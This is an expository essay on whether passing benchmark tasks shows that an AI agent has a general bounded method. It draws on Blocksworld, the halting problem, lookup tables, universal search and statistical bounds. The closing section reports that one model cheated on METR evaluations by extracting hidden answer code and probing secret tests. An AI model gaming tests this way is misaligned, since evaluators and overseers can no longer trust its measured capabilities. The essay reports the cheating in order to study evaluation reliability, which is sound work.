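# Whether task-by-task evaluation of AI agents establishes a general bounded method

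## What would it mean for an AI agent to have a general bounded method?

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by choosing an action, receiving the result, and then choosing the next. Some agents steer robots or play games. Others are language models that write code, run it and use the output to decide what to do next. Developers and outside evaluators mostly judge agents with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks with a way to check each answer, and publish the share of tasks an agent solved. An agent with a high share may have learned how to do that kind of task, as readers often infer, but it could also have produced the same record with a separate trick for each task, with answers it had met before, or with a method that breaks down on slightly larger tasks.

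A general bounded method is a single fixed procedure that solves every task in a stated family within a limit set in advance. The limit may be on steps, time, money or failure rate. Whether a benchmark record can establish that an agent has such a method depends on the exact claim made about the agent, and "it can do these tasks" can mean at least four different things.

### Tasks, policies and budgets

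*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "general intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone names the tasks it covers, and it defines the terms below for agents of any kind. A task is an environment together with a rule for scoring what happens in it. The environment returns a new observation after each action, and the agent succeeds if its score, averaged over any randomness, reaches a threshold fixed beforehand. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given the goal and everything it has observed so far. A policy can involve chance, so a language model that receives the same puzzle twice may answer differently.

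A task family is a set of tasks that share the same kinds of observation and action and some common structure, but differ in size, layout or goal. Many families are infinite. A task distribution gives the probability of each kind of task appearing in a test or in use. A resource budget limits the computation, memory, practice runs, clock time and calls to outside tools that the agent may use.

Whether an agent solves a problem can depend on its budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Within those limits, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. In further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, it solved three more,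 at a cost of $363 to $1,384 per solution. Whether Astra can solve one of those three problems therefore depends on how much it may spend and how many attempts it gets.

### One rule for any number of blocks

Blocksworld illustrates these terms. Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance, but researchers in automated planning (the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal) have used it more than any other example since the 1960s because it is clear and simple. The version that Gupta and Nau (1992) analysed in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* has a finite number of blocks and a table large enough to hold them all. Each block sits on the table or on one other block, and has at most one block on top of it. The only action is to move a clear block (one with nothing on top of it) onto the table or onto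 another clear block. A task consists of a starting arrangement and a description of the towers wanted at the end. The family contains every solvable task, for every number n of blocks.

One rule solves every problem in the family by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most once to the table and at most once onto a tower, so n blocks take at most 2n moves. Planning programs often split a move into two actions, picking a block up and putting it down, which makes the bound 4n actions. In an example with three blocks, c starts on top of a, b starts alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. The rule puts c on the table, then b on c, then a on b, which takes three moves against a bound of six.

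The rule names no particular block. If it did, it would not be general, because an instruction such as "move a onto b" means nothing in a puzzle without a block a. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) make the same point about planning in general. They note that the available actions change with the objects, so a general policy cannot simply choose from a fixed list of named actions. It has to use properties that every task in the family shares, such as whether a block is clear.

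A second agent might store solutions to 50 Blocksworld puzzles and solve each one by looking up its plan. On a test made of those 50 puzzles it scores 100%, the same as an agent that follows the rule, and its plans may even be shorter. But only the agent that follows the rule can solve a 51st puzzle. A longer list would not help much, because five labelled blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives 251,001 pairs of start and finish. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, which gives roughly 3.5 million billion pairs.

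The rule wastes moves. Suppose four blocks already form the lower part of the tower that the goal requires, and the fifth lies on the table. One move would finish the task, but the rule uses seven because it takes the tower apart and rebuilds it. Gupta and Nau also give a procedure that moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and they prove that its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest possible plan.

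Finding the shortest plan every time, however, is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau prove. This means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for many other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from deadlocks, in which blocks obstruct one another and none can move straight to its final position. One has to go to the table first, and a well-chosen one may free several others at once. Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that Blocksworld has general policies but no optimal general policy, at least among policies that choose each action in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size.

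How easily the shortest plan can be found depends on the family of tasks. Slaney and Thiébaux's program finds shortest plans fairly well for up to about 150 blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower family, in which no tower holds more than one of the blocks that the goal mentions, and the lowest of those blocks already stands on the table. The shortest plan in this family takes two actions for every block that covers one the goal mentions, plus two for each mentioned block after the first. No such formula is known for the full Blocksworld family, but a general bounded method does not require one. It has to keep to its stated bound on every task, such as 2n moves for n blocks.

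### Four claims

In what follows, T is the task family, τ is a single task in it, and A is an agent. The limit for task τ is b(τ), which is set in advance by one formula. In Blocksworld, for example, it could be 2n moves for a puzzle with n blocks. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

1. For every task, some agent succeeds: ∀τ ∈ T ∃A: A solves τ.
2. One agent succeeds on every task tested. With D for the finite list of tests: ∀τ ∈ D: A solves τ.
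3. One agent succeeds within the budget on a random task with probability at least 1 − δ. With μ for the task distribution and δ for the tolerated rate of failure: Pr(A solves τ within b(τ)) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is a random draw from μ.
4. One agent meets one bound on every task in the family: ∀τ ∈ T: A solves τ within b(τ).

Only claim 4 describes a general bounded method. It implies the other claims if the tests come from the family and the same limits apply throughout. If one agent meets the bound on every task in the family, then each task has an agent that solves it, that one agent passes every test, and it succeeds on a task drawn at random from any distribution over the family.

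None of the other claims implies claim 4. Claim 1 allows a different agent for each task because its quantifiers are in the order "∀τ ∃A", whereas "∃A ∀τ" requires the same agent for every task. For each Blocksworld puzzle, somebody could write a program that only prints the answer to that puzzle. Every puzzle would then be solved by some program, even though none of the programs would have a method.

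Claim 2 does not establish whether the agent can solve the untested tasks in the family, as the stored list of 50 solutions shows. It also does not give a success rate on random tasks unless we know how the evaluators chose the tests. Nor does a high success rate on random tasks establish Claim 2, since an agent that solves 99% of them may still fail a particular test.

Claim 3 comes nearer to a general method, but an agent can satisfy it while failing on infinitely many tasks. Suppose an agent applies the rule correctly to puzzles of up to 100 blocks and fails on every larger one. If 999 in 1,000 of the puzzles it receives have at most 100 blocks, it satisfies claim 3 with δ = 0.001. If a user gives the same agent only 200-block puzzles, its success rate falls to zero because the distribution of puzzles has changed.

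In a finite family, claim 3 can sometimes amount to claim 4. If a deterministic agent faces 50 equally likely puzzles, each puzzle has a probability of 2%, so a success rate of at least 99% rules out failure on any of them. This argument works only if every task has a probability greater than δ, which is 1% here. That is impossible in an infinite family, because the probabilities add up to one and so only finitely many tasks can exceed any given δ above zero.

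### What a benchmark score gives directly

A perfect score establishes claim 2 for the tested list, and a lower score establishes it for the tasks the agent solved. The other three claims go beyond one agent's results on one list.

Evaluators sometimes pool the results of many agents, which produces evidence for claim 1, but again only for the tasks tested. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted the problems in a benchmark of difficult mathematics that any model had solved on any run. The total was 165 of 290 (57%), while the best single run solved 29%. Some of that gap came from chance variation between runs of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% in one run, but 46% when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 runs got it right. Epoch AI points out that the single-run figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to use a model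 on such problems. The gap is similar for the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by people or machines by 29 October 2026, while Astra solved 2 in its scored run.

Claim 3 requires a statistical inference. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to conflate. "Benchmark accuracy" is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Claim 3 concerns generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error because the benchmark questions are a sample of that population. Two language models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

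Even a good score on hard tasks may be misleading evidence for claim 4. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several language models one attempt at each of 45 newly generated Blocksworld puzzles with between 5 and 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 34. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 29. Those programs work on any planning domain and have no built-in information about blocks, so the models' results are impressive. Gemini's reasoning traces also show that it often used the rule described above, unstacking everything and then building. But a short program that followed this rule without mistakes would solve all 45. Claim 4 requires an agent to carry out a general method over several hundred blocks, not just to state it.

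It is easy to mistake the tasks tested for the tasks solved. Bohnet and colleagues cite this work as confirming that language models can produce valid plans for puzzles of up to 477 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues give 477 as the size of the largest puzzle in the test set, and they report that even Gemini 3 Pro failed to solve about a quarter of that set.

Claim 2 is enough for someone who only ever needs the listed tasks done, and a stored list of solutions will do. But most users' agents will meet tasks that nobody tested. When Bohnet and colleagues increased the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks together in Blocksworld puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro kept producing valid plans until the product of the three numbers reached roughly 40,000, after which failures became frequent. An evaluator who had stopped at half that size would have recorded a long run of successes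 without measuring where failures become frequent. With the rule, a user can work out beforehand that a puzzle of 1,000 blocks will take no more than 2,000 moves, even if nobody has tried one that large.

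## Can every task be solved without any one method that solves them all?

Every task in a family can be solvable even when no one method solves them all. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program, started on a given input, will eventually stop. Each pair of a program and an input is one task, and the answer is "yes" if the program stops and "no" if it runs forever. For any one of these tasks, either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no" gives the right answer.

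No program prints the right answer for every task. The proof goes back to work that Alan Turing published in 1937, and it starts by assuming that such a program, H, exists. A programmer could then use H to write another program, G, which runs H on G's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H prints "yes" and stopping at once if H prints "no". H is wrong about G in both cases, so H cannot exist.

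Swapping "for every" and "there is" therefore turns a true statement into a false one. With T for the family of all halting questions:

- ∀τ ∈ T ∃A: A answers τ correctly. This is true.
- ∃A ∀τ ∈ T: A answers τ correctly. This is false.

The only difficulty is choosing the program for each task. Always choosing correctly between the two trivial programs would require solving the halting problem.

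As with the stored Blocksworld plans, a program could score 100% on a test of 1,000 halting questions by storing the answers. Finding those answers is harder, because running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a year may or may not stop later.

Tests of animals can have the same weakness. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) discusses experiments in which a bottlenose dolphin called Talon saw two quantities and earned a reward for choosing the smaller. If the quantities are dots on two boards, the correct policy for any one pair of boards is either "choose left" or "choose right", which takes one bit to store. If an experimenter showed the same pair every time, a subject could learn that bit from one trial without ever comparing the quantities.

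Random variation removes this option, but a subject may still succeed without counting. Hernández-Orallo describes a program that scatters 100 random points over each board and picks the board where fewer points land on a dot. It chooses correctly about 87% of the time, and many studies count 80% as success. The program applies the same procedure to every pair of boards, but it sometimes fails.

Turing's result concerns the family of all programs, and narrower families can be easier. Existing software can prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Limiting memory also makes the halting problem solvable. A deterministic computer with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is a number about 300,000 digits long. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Running a program for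 that many steps and checking whether it has stopped is therefore a general bounded method for every program on the machine, though it is useless in practice because nobody could wait that long.

### A separate solution for each size

In the halting problem, the choice of program could change with every task. In a less extreme case, it changes only with the task's size. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, calls this non-uniform computation. The usual model is a circuit, a network of logic gates with a fixed number of input wires. A circuit built for 10-bit inputs cannot accept an 11-bit input, so covering every input length takes an infinite sequence of circuits.

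The same idea has a second form, in which one program receives an extra string of "advice" that depends only on the input's length. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain why the two forms are equivalent. An engineer can turn the program into a circuit for each input length, with the advice wired in. Conversely, the advice can describe the circuit for that length, and the program can simulate it.

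A yes-or-no problem is in the class P/poly if a sequence of circuits, one for each input length, can solve it and a single polynomial limits the size of them all. The circuits need not share a design, and there may be no procedure for constructing the next one in the sequence.

A version of the halting problem shows that every task can be solvable even when no single method solves them all. The lecture notes *Non Uniform Computation* write a whole number n in binary and read the digits as the code of a program together with its input. They represent the question "does this program stop?" as a row of n ones. The inputs become very long, but each length has only one halting question, so one bit of advice for that length is enough to answer it. A machine checks that its input consists entirely of ones, reads the bit and prints the answer.

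Each question has a small, fast solution, and the advice for the first 1,000 lengths would fit in 125 bytes. But no program can produce all of these solutions or print the advice for every length, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

More ordinary problems can have 2^n inputs of n bits, so when n is 100, a polynomial amount of advice is far too short to list an answer for each one. The machine has to handle most inputs by some kind of rule, even if the rule changes at the next length.

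*Boolean circuits* (Arora and Barak, 2012) opens with a remark by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton suggesting that efficiency might work this way too. Their example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time program solves SAT at every size. Karp and Lipton pointed out that each size ℓ might still have its own very short program that handles every formula of that size in ℓ² steps. But they also found that if polynomial-size circuits could solve SAT, an apparently endless hierarchy of increasingly hard problem classes would collapse to a finite number of levels, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

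Developers of AI agents can create a similar arrangement unintentionally. A language model works inside a harness, the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that connects it to an environment. Suppose a team sees its agent fail on 10-block puzzles and writes a new prompt for them, then does the same for 20-block and 50-block puzzles. The prompts then act as advice. Good scores show that some prompt works at each of the three sizes, but the team may have to write a fourth for 100-block puzzles.

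### Lookup tables

A lookup table goes further, storing a separate answer for every possible input. Philosophers have argued about such tables mainly in connection with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. In 1981 Ned Block described a program that would pass by retrieving each reply from a store of every sensible conversation that could fit into the test. Block concluded that passing the test does not prove intelligence, since this program only looks up its replies.

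Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a similar table against people who claim that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He supposes that two people would exchange at most 10^20 bits, a very generous limit, before one felt sure that the other was conscious. The table lists every possible conversation up to that length, with the next reply that a particular person would make. It would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program could in principle look up each reply. Aaronson concludes that sceptics cannot simply call the task impossible for a computer. They have to argue that every successful program would need an astronomical amount of time, memory or code, which he sees little hope of proving with present mathematics.

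Aaronson credits Block himself, Ian Parberry, Hector Levesque and Stuart Shieber with drawing attention earlier to how the resources grow with the length of the conversation. They were writing about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding anything. Critics replied that readers find Searle's conclusion plausible because they imagine something as simple as a giant table, which could never exist. If a compact and fast program passed the test, we would have to explain how it did so with so few resources, and the explanation would probably involve concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but is reluctant to say that efficiency could make the difference between a conscious program and an unconscious one.

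The computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned whether the table would be unintelligent. If researchers had a working computer model of a human mind, they could automatically convert it into a table that behaved identically. McDermott argued that anyone willing to attribute mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table.

Whether a lookup table is intelligent is a separate question from whether it is general, and generality is easier to judge in arithmetic. Suppose an agent has to multiply two numbers of up to ten digits. There are 10^10 choices for each number, so a full table has 10^20 entries. Each product takes up to 67 bits, so storing the table would take about 840 million one-terabyte drives. A machine that calculated a billion entries a second would need more than 3,000 years to fill it. Schoolbook multiplication instead multiplies each digit of one number by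 each digit of the other, which makes at most 100 small products, and adds up the results.

| Digits in each number | Entries in a full table | Digit products by the schoolbook method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 25 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 100 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 400 |

The schoolbook method also relies on a table, the single-digit products that children memorise. That table has only 100 entries, and the rule for combining them works for numbers of any length.

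For numbers of up to ten digits, the large table is itself a general bounded method. It gives the right product for every pair, and one retrieval may take less time than computing 100 digit products and adding them, so a limit on time alone would favour the table. But the table is very large, and it has no answer for an 11-digit number. Covering 11 digits would make it 100 times larger. Even if somebody had filled in the table by running the schoolbook method on every pair, as in McDermott's conversion, it would contain the method's results but could not apply the method to longer numbers.

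Knowing the size of an agent's memory can make a test more informative. An agent with a petabyte of memory (1,000 terabytes) could hold about one in 840,000 of the ten-digit products. If it correctly answers several dozen questions drawn at random, we can be almost certain that it is calculating rather than retrieving complete products. It may still make mistakes on rare combinations of digits or fail on longer numbers.

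Hernández-Orallo combines storage and time into one score by adding the length of the agent's program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Doubling the number of steps therefore adds only one point, the same as storing one more bit. The full multiplication table would score about 6.7 × 10^21, nearly all of it from storage. A schoolbook program of 10,000 bits that took 1,000 steps would score about 10,010.

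### Universal search

The logarithm makes sense given Levin search, a procedure that Leonid Levin published in 1973 and that Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Levin search applies to problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Factoring is an example, since anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

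Levin search runs every possible program in parallel. An l-bit program gets 2^−l of the computing time, so short programs get the most. The search checks each output and stops when one passes. If some l-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin search finds a solution within 2^l × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of this bound is l + log₂ t, the same sum of program length and log time that Hernández-Orallo uses.

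A simpler variant by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi puts all programs in a numbered list. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The tenth program gets about one step in 1,000, and the fiftieth about one in 10^15.

Levin search is one fixed procedure for all problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. For each problem, it is as fast as the best program, apart from a constant factor that stays the same as the inputs grow. But this factor doubles with each extra bit in the program's length, so it can be enormous. If the best program is 100 bits long, about 12 characters of text, and takes one second including the check, Levin search is guaranteed to find an answer within 2^100 seconds, or roughly 4 × 10^22 years.

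Hutter constructs a procedure that avoids this multiplying factor and also covers problems without a quick check. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it, and divides its computing time among three activities:

1. It spends 10% on listing all possible proofs in order of length. It looks for a proof that some program always gives the right answer within some time limit.
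2. It spends another 10% on calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
3. It spends the remaining 80% on running whichever proven program has the lowest limit so far. It starts again with twice as many steps whenever the program fails to finish.

Hutter proves the following bound for an input x and any program p that provably solves the problem within the limit t_p(x):

time ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

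On large inputs, the procedure is therefore about five times slower than the fastest program that has a proof and an easily calculated time limit. Nobody needs to know the program or the proof beforehand. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n grids of numbers, which takes n²(2n − 1) operations by the standard method. A method that takes about n^2.81 operations has been known since 1969. If an n² log n method and its proof exist, the running time of Hutter's procedure already grows at that rate, even though nobody has discovered the method.

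The difficulty is the size of the constants c_p and d_p, which do not depend on the input but grow exponentially with the length of the proof, the program and the formula for the time limit. Hutter gives c_p as 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof would fit in a couple of lines of text, yet it would make 40 × 2^(L+1) alone almost 10^303. He admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous".

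The notation that computer scientists use for running times leaves out constants, so such numbers are easy to overlook. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) summarises Hutter's result as a running time of O(t_p), apart from the factor of 5. That is correct, but Hutter calls the notation potentially misleading and presents his work as a warning about what it hides. Aaronson makes a similar point about chess. Perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board might take about 10^60 steps, but a theory of growth rates treats this number as a constant because the board's size is fixed.

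The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters for these constants. For every solvable problem of the right kind, there is a constant that makes the guarantee true, but neither Levin nor Hutter provides one constant that works for every problem. A user also can't calculate the constant for a new problem without knowing something about the program that solves it. Both procedures are general within their class of problems, but neither comes with a useful limit that a user could set in advance for the whole class. The limit can be calculated for a single problem with a known solver, but then the user would do better to run the solver.

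There are two reasons not to dismiss universal search entirely. Hutter notes that the proof search does not depend on the input, so a version that remembered its progress would incur the overhead c_p only once per problem. He also points to researchers who successfully applied Levin search to difficult machine-learning problems, despite its large factor. The guarantees are worst-case bounds, and a search that tries promising programs first may do much better.

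### Specialists and a dispatcher

If the list of tasks is finite, separate solutions can be combined into a single method. Suppose each task has its own specialist program that solves it within some time limit. A programmer can add a dispatcher that compares an incoming task with the list and starts the matching specialist. The combined program solves every task on the list, and its time limit is the largest of the specialists' limits plus the time needed for matching.

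A dispatcher built from Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath results could store a successful run for each problem that any model had solved and replay it on request. It would be a single agent with the pooled score of 57%, but it would have no stored run for a new problem.

The construction works only if the dispatcher can tell the tasks apart. Two mazes might look identical from the entrance, but one has the exit on the left and a pit on the right, while the other has them reversed. Going left solves the first and going right solves the second, but no single policy reliably solves both, because the agent has to choose before it can see any difference. Written questions with different wording never cause this problem, but a robot or a game-playing agent may well face it.

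Even when the tasks are easy to tell apart, a program that adds a specialist for every new task will eventually run out of space, and its developers have to do more work each time. A general rule can stay the same length as the family of tasks grows. If a team keeps adding special cases to raise a benchmark score, the growth of the code is a sign that the agent is not acquiring a general rule.

A program made of special cases can still be fully general. Aaronson asks whether 432,150 is composite, that is, whether it has factors other than 1 and itself. The question is hard for a person who treats it as one about large numbers in general, but very easy for someone who notices the final zero. He suggests that the difficulty depends on whether the person knows a fast method for some family of questions that includes this one, and recognises that it belongs to that family. A program could do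 the same by printing "composite" for any number above zero that ends in 0 and sending all other numbers to a general test. The two methods would together cover infinitely many tasks, and the program would only need to check the last digit to choose between them.

The halting problem also has only two specialists, and for each question one of them has the right answer, but no algorithm can always choose the right one. Most collections of specialists fall between these extremes, and the resources used to choose should count toward the agent's total. If a person reads each task and chooses the agent's tool, that person is doing part of the work, which a score for the agent alone would leave out.

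When the dispatcher cannot tell which specialist to use, it may be able to try them in turn. With 50 specialists that each need at most 10 seconds, including a check of the answer, this takes at most 500 seconds. Levin search does much the same with an unlimited supply of specialists, which is why its guarantees are so weak. Trial and error also needs a reliable check and a way to recover from wrong attempts. A program can discard a wrong pair of factors, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot go back and try a different grip.

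## What do passed tests show about tasks that were not tested?

A long run of passes can show that an agent probably fails on only a small share of the tasks in a family. It cannot show that the agent never fails. Even the weaker conclusion depends on these conditions:

- The developers fixed the agent before testing began.
- The evaluators drew the tasks independently from the distribution that the conclusion is about.
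- Every recorded pass is a real success.

Suppose that all of them hold and that the agent fails on a share p of tasks. It passes one random task with probability 1 − p, and m random tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^m. An agent that fails on 3% of tasks would pass 100 in a row only 4.8% of the time, so a perfect record on 100 tasks suggests that the true failure rate is lower. Evaluators usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives

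p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Tasks passed, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of passes gives nearly the same answer unless there are very few passes. To show a failure rate below 1%, an agent needs 299 passes with no failures. If the evaluators decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need 473 tests.

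The 95% means that, whatever the agent's true failure rate, the method sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is reliable, which would also depend on how common reliable agents are.

The bound shrinks as the agent passes more tests but never reaches zero, so it supports claim 3 (success on a random task with high probability) but not claim 4 (success on every task). If 1 in 1,000 randomly drawn Blocksworld puzzles has more than 100 blocks, the earlier agent that fails on all such puzzles would still pass 299 random puzzles in a row about 74% of the time. The evaluators would then correctly conclude that it fails on less than 1% of puzzles, even though it fails on infinitely many.

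### Choosing the best of many agents

Developers often test many versions of an agent and report the best one. Suppose 50 agents each succeed on 80% of tasks, and chance alone decides which tasks each one fails. On a test of 100 tasks, the top score will average about 88%. The winner is no better than the others, and on 100 new tasks it would average 80%.

A perfect record can mislead in the same way. If 50 agents each fail on 3% of tasks, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them passes all 100 tasks in a test. The chance is lower if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, as they probably would if they were one language model given 50 different prompts.

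The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks. Evaluators can also allow for the selection by dividing the 5% chance of error by the number of agents. With 50 agents, the chance of error for each is 0.1%, and 100 straight passes then show only that the winner's failure rate is below 6.7%. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 688 straight passes. Readers can't do either calculation unless they know how many versions the developers tried.

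### Learning from the tasks used for testing

Developers also change agents after seeing where they fail, and a learning algorithm does this automatically. Angshul Majumdar, whose preprint on general intelligence supplied the definitions of task and budget used earlier, applies a standard bound to this problem. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between an agent's score on its n training tasks and its score on new tasks is at most

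√(2I / n)

Here I is the mutual information between the finished agent and its training tasks, which measures how much the agent reveals about the particular tasks it trained on. When the agent is chosen from 50 candidates, I is at most ln 50, or about 3.9, so the bound for 100 tasks is 28 percentage points. The actual gap in the example above was about 8.5 points.

The inequality implies that the smaller I is, meaning the less an agent has absorbed about particular training tasks, the closer its score on them should be to its score on new ones. An agent that ignored its training tasks would have no gap on average, though it might score badly on both. Majumdar infers the reverse, that when I is small, success on the training tasks cannot reliably show that an agent will do well more broadly.

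Anirudha Majumdar, a different researcher, uses a related bound to train robots. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), he, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar set out to learn control policies with a guarantee about new environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their method has three steps:

1. Before looking at the training environments, the developers choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies.
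2. Training in N sampled environments produces a second distribution, P, which favours policies that did well. The robot draws its policy at random from P.
3. The developers calculate a limit on the robot's average cost in new environments, where cost runs from 0 for success to 1 for failure.

In one common form, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments:

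cost in new environments ≤ cost in training + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

The term KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the robot's policies from the original distribution. The training algorithm is designed to minimise the whole right-hand side, so it may produce a slightly worse training result to keep this term small. The researchers applied the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and flew a small drone through different arrangements of obstacles.

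With 1,000 training environments, a KL term of 10 and 95% confidence, the bound on the loss in new environments is 9.3 points above the training loss. If the KL term is 100, the gap grows to 23 points. With 10,000 environments and a KL term of 10, it falls to 3 points.

This approach has the advantage of using the same environments for both training and the guarantee. A separate test can give a much tighter limit, since 1,000 passes in new environments would put the failure rate below 0.3%. Both methods assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the sample. A drone trained among widely spaced obstacles has no guarantee in a dense forest. Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee covers only average performance, so the drone could still crash every time in some environments.

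### One success in k tries, or success every time

A language-model agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two measures for such agents. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

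Which of these matters depends on the use. A programmer who can check the results may be happy with one working solution out of ten, but a customer who asks an agent to cancel a booking needs it to work every time. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. The agent's budget should include all k attempts and the checking.

Repeated attempts at each task can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. For example, agent A might have a 75% chance of solving every task, while agent B always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest.

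| | Average on one attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75% | almost 100% | 6% |
| Agent B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Agent A can do every task, but not reliably. Agent B always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, so retrying the ones it fails will not help.

Repeating the same tasks does not make up for testing too few of them. If an agent passes each of 10 random tasks 10 times, it has 100 passes, but the evaluators have sampled only 10 tasks from the family. At 95% confidence, the share of tasks on which it often fails could still be as high as 26%. Similar tasks cause a milder version of this problem, because ten small variants of one puzzle provide less information than ten unrelated puzzles.

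Rare successes are hard to measure too, which matters when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will usually fail all of its first 100, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

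Højmark and colleagues examined two shortcuts that other researchers had proposed for estimating an agent's success rate. One divides a task into milestones, measures the chance of reaching each from the one before, and multiplies the results. When they judged success only by the final answer, the true success rate fell outside the method's margin of error on seven of ten tasks. Its estimates were too low because agents sometimes reached the answer without passing the milestones in order.

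In the other shortcut, a human expert picks the most promising of several suggestions from the agent at each step. To account for this help, the evaluators at least halve the estimated success rate for each step, even if the expert always picks the agent's first suggestion. An agent that needed no help over ten steps would therefore receive an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024.

### When a recorded pass is not a success

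The formula for a perfect record uses the scoring program's count of passes. If the program wrongly passes an agent on 2% of tasks, the true failure rate could be almost 3% even when the recorded rate is below 1%, and more tests will not remove this error.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compares automatic scoring with human review. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. It gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects and scored the results with tests written by the projects' own programmers. The agent passed on 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

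Four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do a task from scratch.

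The samples are small. By the same formula as before, finding no acceptable submissions among 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, and finding none among the four that passed the tests is compatible with a rate of up to 53%. METR also notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that its harness was basic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has since fallen far behind the best models, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. But passing the tests and producing code that a project can use are still different kinds of success, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

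An agent may also pass by exploiting the test. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

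The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
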